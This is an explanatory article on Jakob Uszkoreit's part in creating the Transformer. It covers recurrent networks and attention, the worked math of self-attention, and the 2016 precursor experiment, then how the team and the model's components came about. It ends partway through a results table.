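# Jakob Uszkoreit's role in "Attention Is All You Need" and the Transformer

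## Recurrent networks, attention and self-attention

Jakob Uszkoreit is a computer scientist who wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) with Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and five other people then working at Google. The paper introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most later large language models. In a note on its first page, the eight list themselves as equal contributors and credit Uszkoreit with proposing that self-attention replace recurrent networks and starting the effort to test this.

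### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

Neural networks work on numbers, so a translation program first turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that training adjusts. A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes these vectors in order, one at a time. After each word it updates a second vector, the hidden state, which serves as a running summary of the text so far. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, give the standard rule, which in slightly simpler notation is:

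hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the vector for word number t, and hₜ₋₁ is the summary after the previous word. W and U are tables of learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses the same W and U at every step, so it can handle sentences of any length.

Computing each summary requires the previous one, hₜ₋₁, so a nine-word sentence takes nine steps in a row however many processors are free. Vaswani and colleagues point out that this rules out parallel work within a single training example. Programmers can still process several sentences at once, but each one takes up memory, so only a few long sentences fit.

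Researchers had found a different problem with recurrence much earlier, in training. A network learns by comparing its output with the correct answer and sending an error signal backward through its steps to adjust the weights. Each step back multiplies the signal by some factor. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) analyze how these factors compound over many steps. Along any one path through the network, each factor is a connection weight times the slope of the squashing function, and the slope of σ never exceeds 0.25. With a weight of 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold per step, and less than a millionth of it remains after ten steps. If the factors are above 1, the signal grows exponentially instead. Either way, the network may never learn that the first word of a sentence matters for the eleventh, even though the equation allows information to travel that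 far.

Their remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), is a recurrent network with a memory cell. The cell connects to itself with a fixed weight of 1, so an error signal can pass back through it without shrinking or growing. An input gate sets how much new material enters the cell, and an output gate sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. Felix Gers and colleagues added a third gate in 1999, which lets the cell clear itself. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report that LSTMs learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

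The LSTM still had to process text in sequence, however, because each hidden state depends on the one before it. Hochreiter's team later listed this among the original design's weaknesses in *xLSTM* (2024), a paper on a redesigned LSTM. They also noted that the cell has difficulty revising a stored value and that, because it holds a single number, the network has to compress whatever it keeps. *An overview of neural architectures for self-supervised audio representation learning* (2025) explains that an LSTM's memory use stays constant and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input, but the sequential dependence still creates a bottleneck when engineers train it on parallel hardware.

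Sutskever and his co-authors, all at Google, ran into this problem. Their translation model processed about 1,700 words per second on one graphics chip (GPU), which was too slow. Because they could not split a sentence's words among chips, they put each of the model's four LSTM layers on a separate chip and used four more chips for the final choice of words. With eight chips, the model processed 6,300 words per second, less than four times the speed of one chip, and training still took about ten days.

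### Encoder and decoder

That model had the two-part structure that most neural translation systems have kept since. An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. In the version of Sutskever and colleagues, the encoder is an LSTM that takes in the English sentence word by word and produces no output until the end. Its final state, a set of 8,000 numbers, becomes the starting state of a second LSTM, the decoder. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every word in the French vocabulary, the program picks a word, and that word becomes the input for the next step. This continues until the decoder produces a symbol that marks the end of the sentence. The decoder receives only those 8,000 numbers about the source, whether the sentence has five words or fifty.

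"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) showed how much the distance between words matters to a recurrent network. The researchers reversed the word order of the source sentences but left the translations in normal order. The model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, rose from 25.9 to 30.6 (higher is better). Reversing the source didn't change the average distance between a word and its translation, but it put the first few source words close to the first few words of the translation. The researchers had no complete explanation for the improvement, but they believed these shorter distances made training easier.

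### Attention between two sentences

Also in September 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio targeted the fixed-size summary in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They conjectured that compressing a whole sentence into one vector made translation quality fall on long sentences. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describe their motive as observation plus "some intuition".

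Their encoder keeps a vector for every source word instead of a single one for the sentence. Two recurrent networks read the source, one forward and one backward, and the vector hⱼ for word j joins the states that the two have reached at that word. It therefore carries something of what comes before and after, with most weight on the near neighbours. Then, each time the decoder is about to write a word, the model does three things:

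1. It scores every source word for relevance. A small neural network takes the decoder's current state and the vector hⱼ and returns a score eᵢⱼ, where i is the position in the translation and j the position in the source.
2. It turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1, using a function called the softmax: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
3. It takes the average of the source vectors under those weights, cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, and hands the result to the decoder.

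Attention scores the items and then averages them, weighted by score. The scoring network learns which French word matches which English one as the rest of the model trains, without being given the matches. It can do this because small changes in the weights make small changes in the output, so the error signal can pass through them. When the trained model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight for "zone" was on "Area", two words further on. The largest weight then moved back one word at a time, to "Economic" for "économique" and "European" for "européenne".

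To test the idea, Bahdanau and colleagues trained a plain encoder-decoder and their own attention model on the same English and French text with the same procedure. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain model scored 17.82 BLEU and the attention model 26.75. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the attention model scored 21.50, higher than the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. The plain model got much worse as test sentences got longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. In one long test sentence about hospital admissions, the attention model correctly translated "based on his status as a health care worker", while the plain model produced French for "based on his state of health".

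This is good evidence that attention helped that network, but weaker evidence that a fixed-size summary cannot work, since Sutskever's team used one and reported no trouble with long sentences. One of their LSTMs, used alone and reading the input backward, scored 30.59 BLEU on the same test set, against 28.45 for the best-trained attention model. The scores are not directly comparable, because Sutskever's network had four layers and a much larger vocabulary, and unknown words lower a BLEU score. Still, a big enough summary could evidently hold a sentence, and attention let a smaller network stop depending on such a summary.

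Attention gives the decoder direct access to any source word, but the Bahdanau model still relies on recurrence. Its encoder and decoder are both recurrent networks, built from gated units similar to the LSTM's. The encoder is slow because it reads the source one word at a time, once in each direction. The decoder cannot score the source words for position i until it has finished position i − 1.

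### Self-attention within one sentence

To produce each word of a translation, Bahdanau's model takes a weighted average of the vectors of the source words. Self-attention applies the same procedure within a single sequence. Each word in a sentence gets a new vector, which is a weighted average of the vectors of the words in that sentence. Self-attention can therefore be applied to any text, without a translation.

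Self-attention existed before Uszkoreit and his co-authors used it in the Transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" cites earlier uses in reading comprehension, summarization and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and mentions "intra-attention" as another name for it. In nearly all earlier work, both kinds of attention were used with a recurrent network. The Transformer uses both without recurrence. Its encoder applies self-attention to the source sentence, and its decoder applies self-attention to the translation so far. Another step in the decoder connects the translation to the source, much as Bahdanau's attention did.

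Two months after the paper, Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, explained the difference with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word "bank" could mean a financial institution or the edge of a river, and only the last word settles it. "River" comes four words after "bank", so a network reading left to right has to carry "bank" in its running summary for four steps before the two meet. A network reading right to left has to carry "river" over the same distance. Each step mixes in another word, and Uszkoreit says earlier research found that the more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for a recurrent network to learn to make it.

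Self-attention compares "bank" with "river" directly, in one step. Suppose the model is computing a new vector for "bank" and, to use invented scores for just three of the words, gives "arrived" a 0, "crossing" a 1 and "river" a 3. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 23.80.

| Word | Invented score | e to that power | Weight |
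|---|---|---|---|
| arrived | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| crossing | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| river | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |

(The weights add up to 1 before rounding.) An extra point of score multiplies a word's weight relative to the others by about 2.7, so a moderate lead in the scores becomes a large lead in the weights. The new vector for "bank" is then

0.04 × (vector for "arrived") + 0.11 × (vector for "crossing") + 0.84 × (vector for "river")

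To use invented numbers again, suppose each vector has only two, the first high for words about water and the second high for words about movement. Let "arrived" be (0, 1), "crossing" (0.5, 1) and "river" (1, 0). The weighted average is about (0.90, 0.16), so the new vector for "bank" is mostly about water. In a real model, the vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and the average covers every word in the sentence, including "bank". The average then passes through a small ordinary network, which produces the vector for the next round. The 2017 Transformer's encoder runs six rounds.

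Uszkoreit writes that the team's English-to-French model behaved this way, with "bank" attending to "river" in a single step. He doesn't report how often the model made or missed such links, so the example is best read as an illustration. The difference between four steps and one follows from how the two networks work, so it needs no experiment to confirm it.

The same independence lets the work run in parallel. To compute the new vector for "bank", the model needs the current vectors of the nine words, which are all available at the start of the round. The new vector for "river" needs the same nine and not the new vector for "bank", so the model can compute all nine new vectors at once. In practice, a program stacks the word vectors into a table and multiplies tables to get all 81 scores, one for each word paired with every word, including itself. Graphics chips are well suited to multiplying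 large tables because they have many small processors that do the same arithmetic on different numbers simultaneously.

The Transformer still has to do some steps in sequence. Each round of attention needs the results of the previous one, but the designers fix the number of rounds in advance, so it does not grow with the length of the sentence. The decoder also produces its translation one word at a time, because each word depends on those before it. During training, the correct translation is already known, so the decoder can process all positions at once, provided that the program blocks each position from using later words. A weighted average is the same whatever order the words are in, so the Transformer has to add information about word order separately. A recurrent network does not need this because it processes the words in order.

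## 2014 to 2016: Uszkoreit's case for dropping recurrence and its first test

Jakob Uszkoreit first came to Google as an intern in 2005 and joined the machine translation project that became Google Translate. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he recalls giving up his PhD to return to Google, and says that people at parties laughed when he told them what he worked on. The translation team kept its algorithms simple so that it could train them on more and more text, until this approach stopped bringing improvements. From 2012 he worked on software to answer questions typed into Google's search engine. He also built the language understanding team for the Google Assistant, according to his speaker biography for the TEDAI conference.

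In his 2024 Wired history of the Transformer, Steven Levy dates Uszkoreit's turn to self-attention to about 2014. Uszkoreit told a16z that he and his colleagues recognized the trouble with recurrent networks two years before the 2017 paper, which would be 2015. Both dates come from memory, and he published nothing on the idea until 2016.

### The argument against recurrence

By his account, Uszkoreit's case for dropping recurrence started from an observation about data. Google's first neural translation system used LSTMs, and as far as he knows, the company never trained it on all the text it had collected, because training was too slow. The search teams had a thousand to ten thousand times more text. On their problems, he told a16z, very crude networks beat LSTMs when engineers trained them on more data. These "bag of words" networks averaged the vectors of all the words in a text and ignored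 their order. They trained 10 to 20 times faster than LSTMs, and in some cases 100 times faster. He cites no published figures for these comparisons. Speed mattered so much to him because a faster network could learn from more text in the same time, which more than made up for its cruder design.

The crude networks had an obvious defect. To a bag of words, a request for all nearby restaurants except Italian ones is the same as a request for all Italian restaurants except nearby ones. Engineers can partly repair this by feeding in pairs of neighboring words, but German can hold a verb back to the very end of a sentence, so no fixed size of word group is large enough. Uszkoreit wanted a network that trained as fast as these and could still connect distant words. His case for self-attention runs roughly as follows:

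1. A recurrent network reads words in order, so it trains slowly and engineers can use only part of the text they have.
2. It also has difficulty learning links between distant words.
3. Self-attention removes both limits.
4. A network built on self-attention should therefore train faster, and on more text, without losing the distant links.

Noam Shazeer, another author of the 2017 paper, explains the hardware problem in more detail in The Batch's interview *AI Transformed*. Current chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. When a program multiplies a single vector by a table of weights, the chip spends 99 percent of the time reading the table from memory. The remedy is to read the table once and use it on many vectors. With a recurrent network, engineers can do this only by running many sentences side by side, which fills up the memory. A network that processes a whole sentence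 at once can use the table on all the words in that sentence.

Self-attention, convolutional networks and bags of words are all fast, so speed alone would not be a reason to choose self-attention. A convolutional network computes each word's new vector from a small window of neighbors and can do this for all words at once. But it needs several layers to connect words that are far apart, and the number of layers grows with the distance. The choice of self-attention over convolution therefore depends on how much connections between distant words matter.

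In "The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine", a 2025 episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem*, Uszkoreit concedes that a network gains speed by working on every word at once but has to do something simpler to each word. It makes up for this by repeating the operation five or six times. His example is "The frog didn't cross the road because it was too tired". In the first round, the vector for "it" can take in information from both "frog" and "road". In a later round, it also draws on "tired", which does not suit an inanimate thing, so the vector moves toward "frog".

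He also doubts that people understand language strictly in order. Someone who hears a shout across a busy street may understand nothing at first and then, half a second later, the whole sentence. He seems to recognize that this is weak support, since he calls such introspective arguments "subtle and tricky".

### What self-attention costs

Vaswani and colleagues compare how the computation the alternatives require grows with the number of words, n, and the length of each word's vector, d. The last column gives the number of steps information needs to travel between the two words farthest apart.

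| Type of layer | Operations per layer | Steps in sequence | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional, window of k words | k × n × d² | constant | logₖ(n) |
| Self-attention among r neighbors only | r × n × d | constant | n / r |

Self-attention compares every word with every word, which takes n² comparisons of about d multiplications each. A recurrent layer multiplies a vector by a d × d table of weights for each of the n words. The logarithm in the convolutional row applies to windows that skip over words, with wider gaps at each layer. With a window of three words, such a network can combine the two ends of a 50-word sentence in one vector after four layers. A network with windows of adjacent words needs 25 layers, because each layer adds only two words to the span that a vector covers.

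The 2017 model used vectors of 512 numbers. For a sentence of 50 words, self-attention needs 50 × 50 × 512, or about 1.3 million operations per layer, and recurrence needs 50 × 512 × 512, or about 13 million. The two are equal at 512 words. At 5,000 words, self-attention needs 12.8 billion operations and recurrence needs 1.3 billion. Translation systems work on single sentences, which are nearly always shorter than 512 words, so the computation needed for long texts was mostly not yet a problem in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to nearby words. With 100 neighbors, self-attention needs only 256 million operations at 5,000 words, but the longest path between two words grows from one step to about 50, which reduces its advantage over recurrence.

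The tenfold saving at 50 words is somewhat misleading, because these formulas leave out constant factors and the small network that processes each word after every round of attention. The number of operations in that network grows as n × d², the same as in a recurrent layer. Adding them brings the total for 50 words to about 14.4 million, slightly more than recurrence. Uszkoreit's case therefore depends on doing fewer steps in sequence, not on doing less arithmetic. A recurrent layer has to do its 13 million operations in 50 successive steps, while a self-attention layer needs only a few steps at any length.

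### The 2016 experiment

Uszkoreit first published a test of attention without recurrence in 2016, with Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström and Dipanjan Das of Google's New York office. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, they trained a network to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They used a Stanford collection of human-labeled sentence pairs, with 549,367 for training and 9,824 for the final test.

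Most systems for this task built an elaborate representation of each sentence and then compared the two. Parikh and colleagues thought that matching up small pieces would often be enough. If Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning, then "It is sunny outside" is false, and a program can discover this by matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny". Their model represents word i of the first sentence by a vector aᵢ and word j of the second by a vector bⱼ. It then works in three steps, given here in slightly simpler notation:

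1. Attend. The model scores every pair of words, one from each sentence, as eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ). F is a small neural network, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average βᵢ = Σⱼ [exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)] bⱼ is the part of the second sentence that corresponds to aᵢ. The same calculation in the other direction gives a counterpart αⱼ for each bⱼ.
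2. Compare. A second network, G, takes each word joined to its counterpart and produces pᵢ = G([aᵢ, βᵢ]) for the first sentence and qⱼ = G([bⱼ, αⱼ]) for the second.
3. Aggregate. The model adds up the comparisons for each sentence, p = Σᵢ pᵢ and q = Σⱼ qⱼ. A final network computes three scores, H([p, q]), and the highest one decides the answer.

F works on one word at a time, so for sentences of 20 and 10 words the model runs it 30 times rather than once for each of the 200 word pairs. No step has to wait for an earlier word to be processed. The basic model also has no information about word order, so shuffling the words in either sentence would not change its answer.

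The researchers then added self-attention as an option, under the name "intra-sentence attention". Before the attend step, each word also receives a weighted average of the words in its own sentence:

aᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ, where the weights wᵢⱼ are the softmax of S(aᵢ) · S(aⱼ) + dᵢ₋ⱼ

S is another small network, and dᵢ₋ⱼ is a learned number that depends only on the distance and direction between the two words. All distances above ten words share one value. This number gives the model a little information about word order without making it process the words one at a time in order. The model then replaces aᵢ with aᵢ and aᵢ′ joined together.

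Cheng, Dong and Lapata had reported the best earlier result on this test in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016), with an LSTM that used self-attention. The basic model matched their accuracy with about a ninth as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), excluding word vectors.

| Model | Test accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoders without attention | 80.6% | 3.0 million |
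| Small LSTM with attention | 83.5% | 252,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues' LSTM | 86.3% | 3.4 million |
| Parikh and colleagues, basic | 86.3% | 382,000 |
| Parikh and colleagues, with self-attention | 86.8% | 582,000 |

This is good evidence that attention can work without a recurrent network, at least on this task. It is much weaker evidence for self-attention. The basic model attends only from one sentence to the other, as Bahdanau's translation model did, and it reached 86.3% accuracy. Self-attention added half a percentage point, or about 49 of the 9,824 test pairs, but it also added 200,000 parameters and another layer of processing. Parikh and colleagues suspected that the extra layer, rather than self-attention itself, helped on some pairs. They reported no equally large model without self-attention, which could have shown whether this was true.

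The task was also much easier than translation, because the sentences had fewer than 80 words and the model chose one of three labels instead of writing text. Some of its mistakes would be serious in translation. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with people and a dog in it, both versions wrongly inferred that horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog. Two of the earlier systems got this pair right. To avoid such mistakes, a translation model would need far better information about word order than dᵢ₋ⱼ provides.

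The experiment also did not measure the speed gain Uszkoreit wanted. Parikh and colleagues calculated that their model needs about as much total computation as an LSTM and can run it in parallel across all the words of a sentence, but they published no running times.

### Doubts about going further

In 2016, a plan to translate without recurrence went against nearly everything that worked. Levy reports that even Uszkoreit's father, the computational linguist Hans Uszkoreit, was skeptical. A skeptic had little reason to reconsider after the new results, because they came from a task where a model that ignored word order could match the best system.

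Uszkoreit wanted to take the method further, but according to Levy, his co-authors preferred to deploy it in Google's products. Their choice was reasonable, because the model already matched the best available one at a ninth of the size. Uszkoreit kept working with Täckström and Das, and his publication list at Google Research includes a 2017 paper he wrote with them and two others on recognizing differently worded questions that have the same meaning. None of his three co-authors from 2016 worked on the Transformer paper.

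### Earlier and parallel work

The note in the 2017 paper does not credit Uszkoreit with inventing self-attention. He was also not the first to publish it, since Parikh and colleagues attribute intra-sentence attention to Cheng and colleagues in the 2016 paper.

That team, at the University of Edinburgh, wanted a network that reads from left to right, as people do, without compressing everything it has read into one summary. Their LSTM keeps a separate memory slot for each word. When it reaches a new word, it scores all the earlier ones, averages their slots weighted by those scores, and uses the result where an ordinary LSTM would use its previous state. On a standard collection of English text, the change lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 115 to 108. But the score for each earlier word depends partly on the average from the step before, so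 the network still has to read in order. Cheng and colleagues used self-attention to improve a recurrent network and thought word-by-word reading was worth keeping, whereas Uszkoreit saw it as the problem.

End-to-end memory networks, from 2015, came closer to dropping recurrence. They store the items of a text in separate slots and use attention to read them several times, with each reading building on the last. Vaswani and colleagues describe this as recurrent attention in place of recurrence along the sequence, and note that it worked well for predicting text and for answering questions in simple language. They therefore claim only that, to the best of their knowledge, the Transformer was the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone to represent both, without convolution or recurrence along the sequence.

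Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter, considers a network he described in 1991 to be a first kind of Transformer. In that network, one part learns to program the weights of another while the second is running, and he called these quickly changing weights "fast weights". *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that the 1991 design is formally equivalent to a simplified form of self-attention.

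The equivalence takes only a little algebra. In the Transformer, each word j has a key kⱼ, which the model uses to score it, and a value vⱼ, which goes into the weighted average. The word whose new vector the model is computing supplies a query, q. Without the softmax, the result is

Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q = W q

Here vⱼ kⱼᵀ is a table of every number in vⱼ multiplied by every number in kⱼ. The sum W is a table of weights, and each new word adds one such product to it. These are the fast weights of 1991. W stays the same size however long the text becomes, so it is a running summary. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, accordingly describe such models as equivalent to RNN-like processors with a fixed-size state.

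The 2017 Transformer keeps the softmax, which prevents the rearrangement. The exponential of kⱼ · q does not split into separate word and query parts that a fixed-size table could hold. The model therefore has to keep every word's key and value available, which is why it can go back to any word directly and why long texts require so much memory and computation. The 1991 network, with its fixed-size table, is closer in this respect to the recurrent networks that Uszkoreit wanted to replace.

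Schmidhuber did have a similar goal. The subtitle of his 1991 report, which Raschka quotes in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, is "An Alternative to Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks". So the ambition to replace recurrent networks was not new in 2014 either. In the reply *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier accepts that the 1991 design corresponds to the Transformer but objects in the subtitle to "erasing the decades that made it scale". The objection seems fair. The algebra gives Schmidhuber a good claim to the arithmetic of keys and values, but it doesn't show that a network could translate with softmax self-attention and no recurrence, and in 2016 nobody had yet published a test of that.

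## 2016 to 2017: naming and building the Transformer

According to Levy's *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here's the Inside Story*, Uszkoreit found his first partner for a larger test, Illia Polosukhin, over lunch in a Google café in 2016. Polosukhin, who worked on answering questions directly on the search page, complained that a network for google.com had to perform well and use little computation, because it had only milliseconds to respond. Uszkoreit suggested self-attention. Polosukhin sometimes worked with Ashish Vaswani, a machine translation specialist in the next building at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups. Vaswani was looking for a big project and joined this one.

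The three wrote a design document called "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". It opened with "We are awesome" and ended with a cartoon of six Transformers, the toy robots, firing lasers in the mountains. In the title, "Iterative" fits the repeated rounds of self-attention in the later work, and "Various Tasks" suggests that the three already had tasks beyond translation in mind.

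### The name and the title

Accounts differ on the reason for the name. Stephen Marche's New Yorker article *Was Linguistic AI Created By Accident?* (2024) gives only one, that Uszkoreit liked the sound. Uszkoreit gave Levy two other reasons, that the mechanism transforms the information it takes in and that he had owned two Transformer toys as a small child. He says the three early members had the name from "day zero".

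The chipmaker NVIDIA, which brought seven of the authors together on stage in March 2024, links the name "Transformer" to an ambition to transform every kind of data, including images and biological data. Gomez said at that event that the ambition was there from the start. But he joined as an intern after the design document was written and says he never understood the name, so his account is weak evidence on this point.

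The document is better evidence because it dates from before anyone knew the model would succeed. The cartoon supports the story about the toys, and "various tasks" supports the general ambition, though it doesn't prove that this ambition led to the name. Uszkoreit may well have liked the sound too, but the New Yorker's claim that he had no other reason is doubtful.

A couple of nights before the conference deadline of May 19, 2017, Uszkoreit realized that the paper needed a title. Llion Jones suggested "Attention Is All You Need", adapted from the Beatles' "All You Need Is Love". He says it took him five seconds, and he didn't expect the others to use it.

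### How the team formed

Polosukhin left Google in early 2017 to start a company, and new people joined the project. Niki Parmar was already working with Uszkoreit on models for search. Jones had heard about self-attention from a colleague, Mat Kelcey, who later told him he wasn't sure the project would work. Łukasz Kaiser, a theoretical computer scientist at Google Brain, joined with his intern Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate from the University of Toronto. Kaiser had helped design the Extended Neural GPU, a convolutional network that "Attention Is All You Need" lists among earlier attempts to reduce sequential computation. He and Gomez thought self-attention was a more radical answer to the problem they were working on, and they agreed to merge the two projects.

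The group's first models translated about as well as LSTM systems, which was more than the 2016 experiment had shown. But "it wasn't better", as Uszkoreit told Levy, so other researchers had little reason to switch apart from speed.

The project started making progress again after Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard colleagues discussing it. Madhumita Murgia's account of this in the Financial Times article *Transformers* (2023) differs from Levy's.

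| | Financial Times, 2023 | Levy in Wired, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A hallway on the Mountain View campus | A corridor in Building 1965, by Kaiser's workspace |
| Speakers | Uszkoreit and Vaswani | Vaswani and Parmar |
| State of the project | Three people with early prototypes that worked | A larger group with a model no better than LSTMs |

Levy's version is better supported on who was speaking, because he quotes Shazeer naming Vaswani and Parmar, whereas Murgia's quotation from Shazeer names nobody. Shazeer had told The Batch only that a few colleagues in the hallway were proposing to replace LSTMs with attention. In both versions, Shazeer heard an existing idea and joined in. They differ on whether he joined a trio's prototype or a project that already had most of the paper's eventual authors.

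Shazeer wrote his own version of the code. He says he asked Kaiser an occasional question, worked alone for a while and came back with "Look, it works." Uszkoreit called this kind of work essential. He told Levy that ideas such as self-attention need very careful implementation by a few experienced "magicians" before they show any sign of working.

The team published no scores from before and after the rewrite, so Shazeer's share of the improvement cannot be determined. Kaiser and Gomez also replaced the original code with a software library called Tensor2Tensor, "greatly improving results", according to the note on the paper's first page.

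### What the contribution footnote credits to each author

| Author | Credit | Where it appears in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention and started the effort to test it | The choice of self-attention for both encoder and decoder |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first Transformer models with Polosukhin; involved in every aspect | The first working models |
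| Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani | The first working models |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position representation; involved in nearly every detail | The scoring formula, the parallel heads and the positional encoding |
| Niki Parmar | Designed, built, tuned and evaluated "countless model variants" | The search for the best version |
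| Llion Jones | Tried new variants; responsible for the first code, efficient inference and visualizations | The original program, faster translation after training, and the pictures of attention |
| Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designed and built parts of Tensor2Tensor | The software that trained the published models |

According to the note, the names are listed in random order. Shazeer was surprised to be listed first in an early draft, and Vaswani is first in the published paper. NVIDIA's report on the 2024 panel nevertheless calls Vaswani the "lead author".

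Google applied for a patent on May 23, 2017, four days after the paper's submission deadline. The US patent *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020) lists all eight as inventors, in the order Shazeer, Gomez, Kaiser, Uszkoreit, Jones, Parmar, Polosukhin and Vaswani. It does not separate their contributions, so the paper's footnote is the more useful record of who did what.

### Scaled dot-product attention

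The Transformer scores a pair of words by taking the dot product of one word's query and the other's key. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

QKᵀ contains the scores for all pairs of words, and multiplying by V gives the weighted averages. Each key has length dₖ, which is 64 in the standard model, so the model divides every score by √dₖ, or 8.

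Dot products are much faster in practice than the small scoring network in Bahdanau's model, because programs can use optimized code for multiplying matrices. Their weakness is that they tend to grow with the length of the vectors. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ, the length of each vector. When dₖ is 64, a typical score is therefore about 8 above or below zero.

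Suppose a word can attend to only two words, with dot products of 8 and 0. Without scaling, the softmax gives them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Small changes in the scores then hardly alter the weights, so the network gets almost no signal about how to improve the weights. After division by 8, the scores are 1 and 0 and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A small change in a dot product then moves the weights about 70 times as much as it did without scaling.

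Vaswani and colleagues say they only suspect this explanation. They cite earlier evidence that unscaled dot products do worse than Bahdanau's method when the vectors are long, but they give no results for a Transformer without scaling. Dot-product attention already existed, and they describe the division by √dₖ as their only change to it.

### Multi-head attention

A weighted average blends everything that goes into it. In "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", the vector for "bank" might need "river" for its meaning and "arrived" for its role in the sentence. One set of weights has to divide itself between them, and the result is a single mixture. Vaswani and colleagues call this a loss of "effective resolution" and use several attention calculations, or heads, to counteract it. In slightly simpler notation, with X for the table of current word vectors:

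headᵢ = Attention(X Aᵢ, X Bᵢ, X Cᵢ)

output = [head₁, head₂, …, head₈] W

1. Each head has its own learned tables Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ, which turn a word's 512 numbers into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each.
2. The eight heads run attention at the same time, each with its own weights.
3. The model joins the eight results into one vector of 512 numbers, and a last learned table, W, mixes them.

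One head can then weight "river" heavily and another "arrived". Each head works with an eighth of the numbers, so eight heads take about as much computation as one full-width head.

The paper's pictures of trained heads show some of this division of labor. In the fifth of the encoder's six layers, many heads connect "making" with the distant words "more difficult", and two others seem to link "its" to the word it refers to. Because the team selected them, these examples show that heads can specialize but not how often they do.

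### Positional encoding

Marche writes that asking language to make sense without word order seems impossible. Vaswani answered him with a question: "How do you know you're purely sequential?" The Transformer does use word order, however. Before the first layer, the model adds to each word's vector a second vector that depends only on the word's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

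PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position and i, from 0 to 255, identifies a pair of numbers in the vector. Each pair works like a clock hand that turns as the position increases. The fastest hand goes around about every six words and the slowest about every 60,000, so together they give each position in a sentence a different pattern.

The reason for using sines and cosines is a rule from school trigonometry. With ω for the speed of one hand,

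sin(ω(pos + k)) = sin(ω pos) cos(ωk) + cos(ω pos) sin(ωk)

The terms cos(ωk) and sin(ωk) depend on the distance k but not on the position. One fixed table of weights can therefore turn the code for any position into the code for the position k words later. The team hoped this would make it easy for a head to learn a rule such as "look three words back" and apply it anywhere in a sentence.

This method is "parameter-free", the footnote's term, because training adjusts none of these numbers. The team also tried position vectors learned during training, with almost the same results. They kept the sines and cosines because these might work on sentences longer than any in training, but the paper includes no test of that.

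### The rest of the model

Each encoder layer has multi-head attention followed by a small feed-forward network, which expands each word's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets any negative numbers to zero and reduces the vector to 512 again. After each step, the model adds the step's input to its output and rescales the result. The team took both the addition and the rescaling from other researchers' work.

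The decoder has the same parts, plus the attention step that connects it to the source sentence. It blocks later words by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Gomez recalls that a mistake in this masking caused some odd behavior.

The model therefore needs more than attention, despite the paper's title. Judging by the sizes of its tables, about 19 million of the standard model's 65 million parameters belong to attention, about 25 million belong to the small networks, and most of the rest are word vectors.

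### Results

The team used one machine with eight GPUs to train a base model for 12 hours and a big model, with vectors twice as long, for three and a half days. They trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. Training compute is given below in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

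| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Cost, German | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system (GNMT) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| Convolutional system (ConvS2S) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
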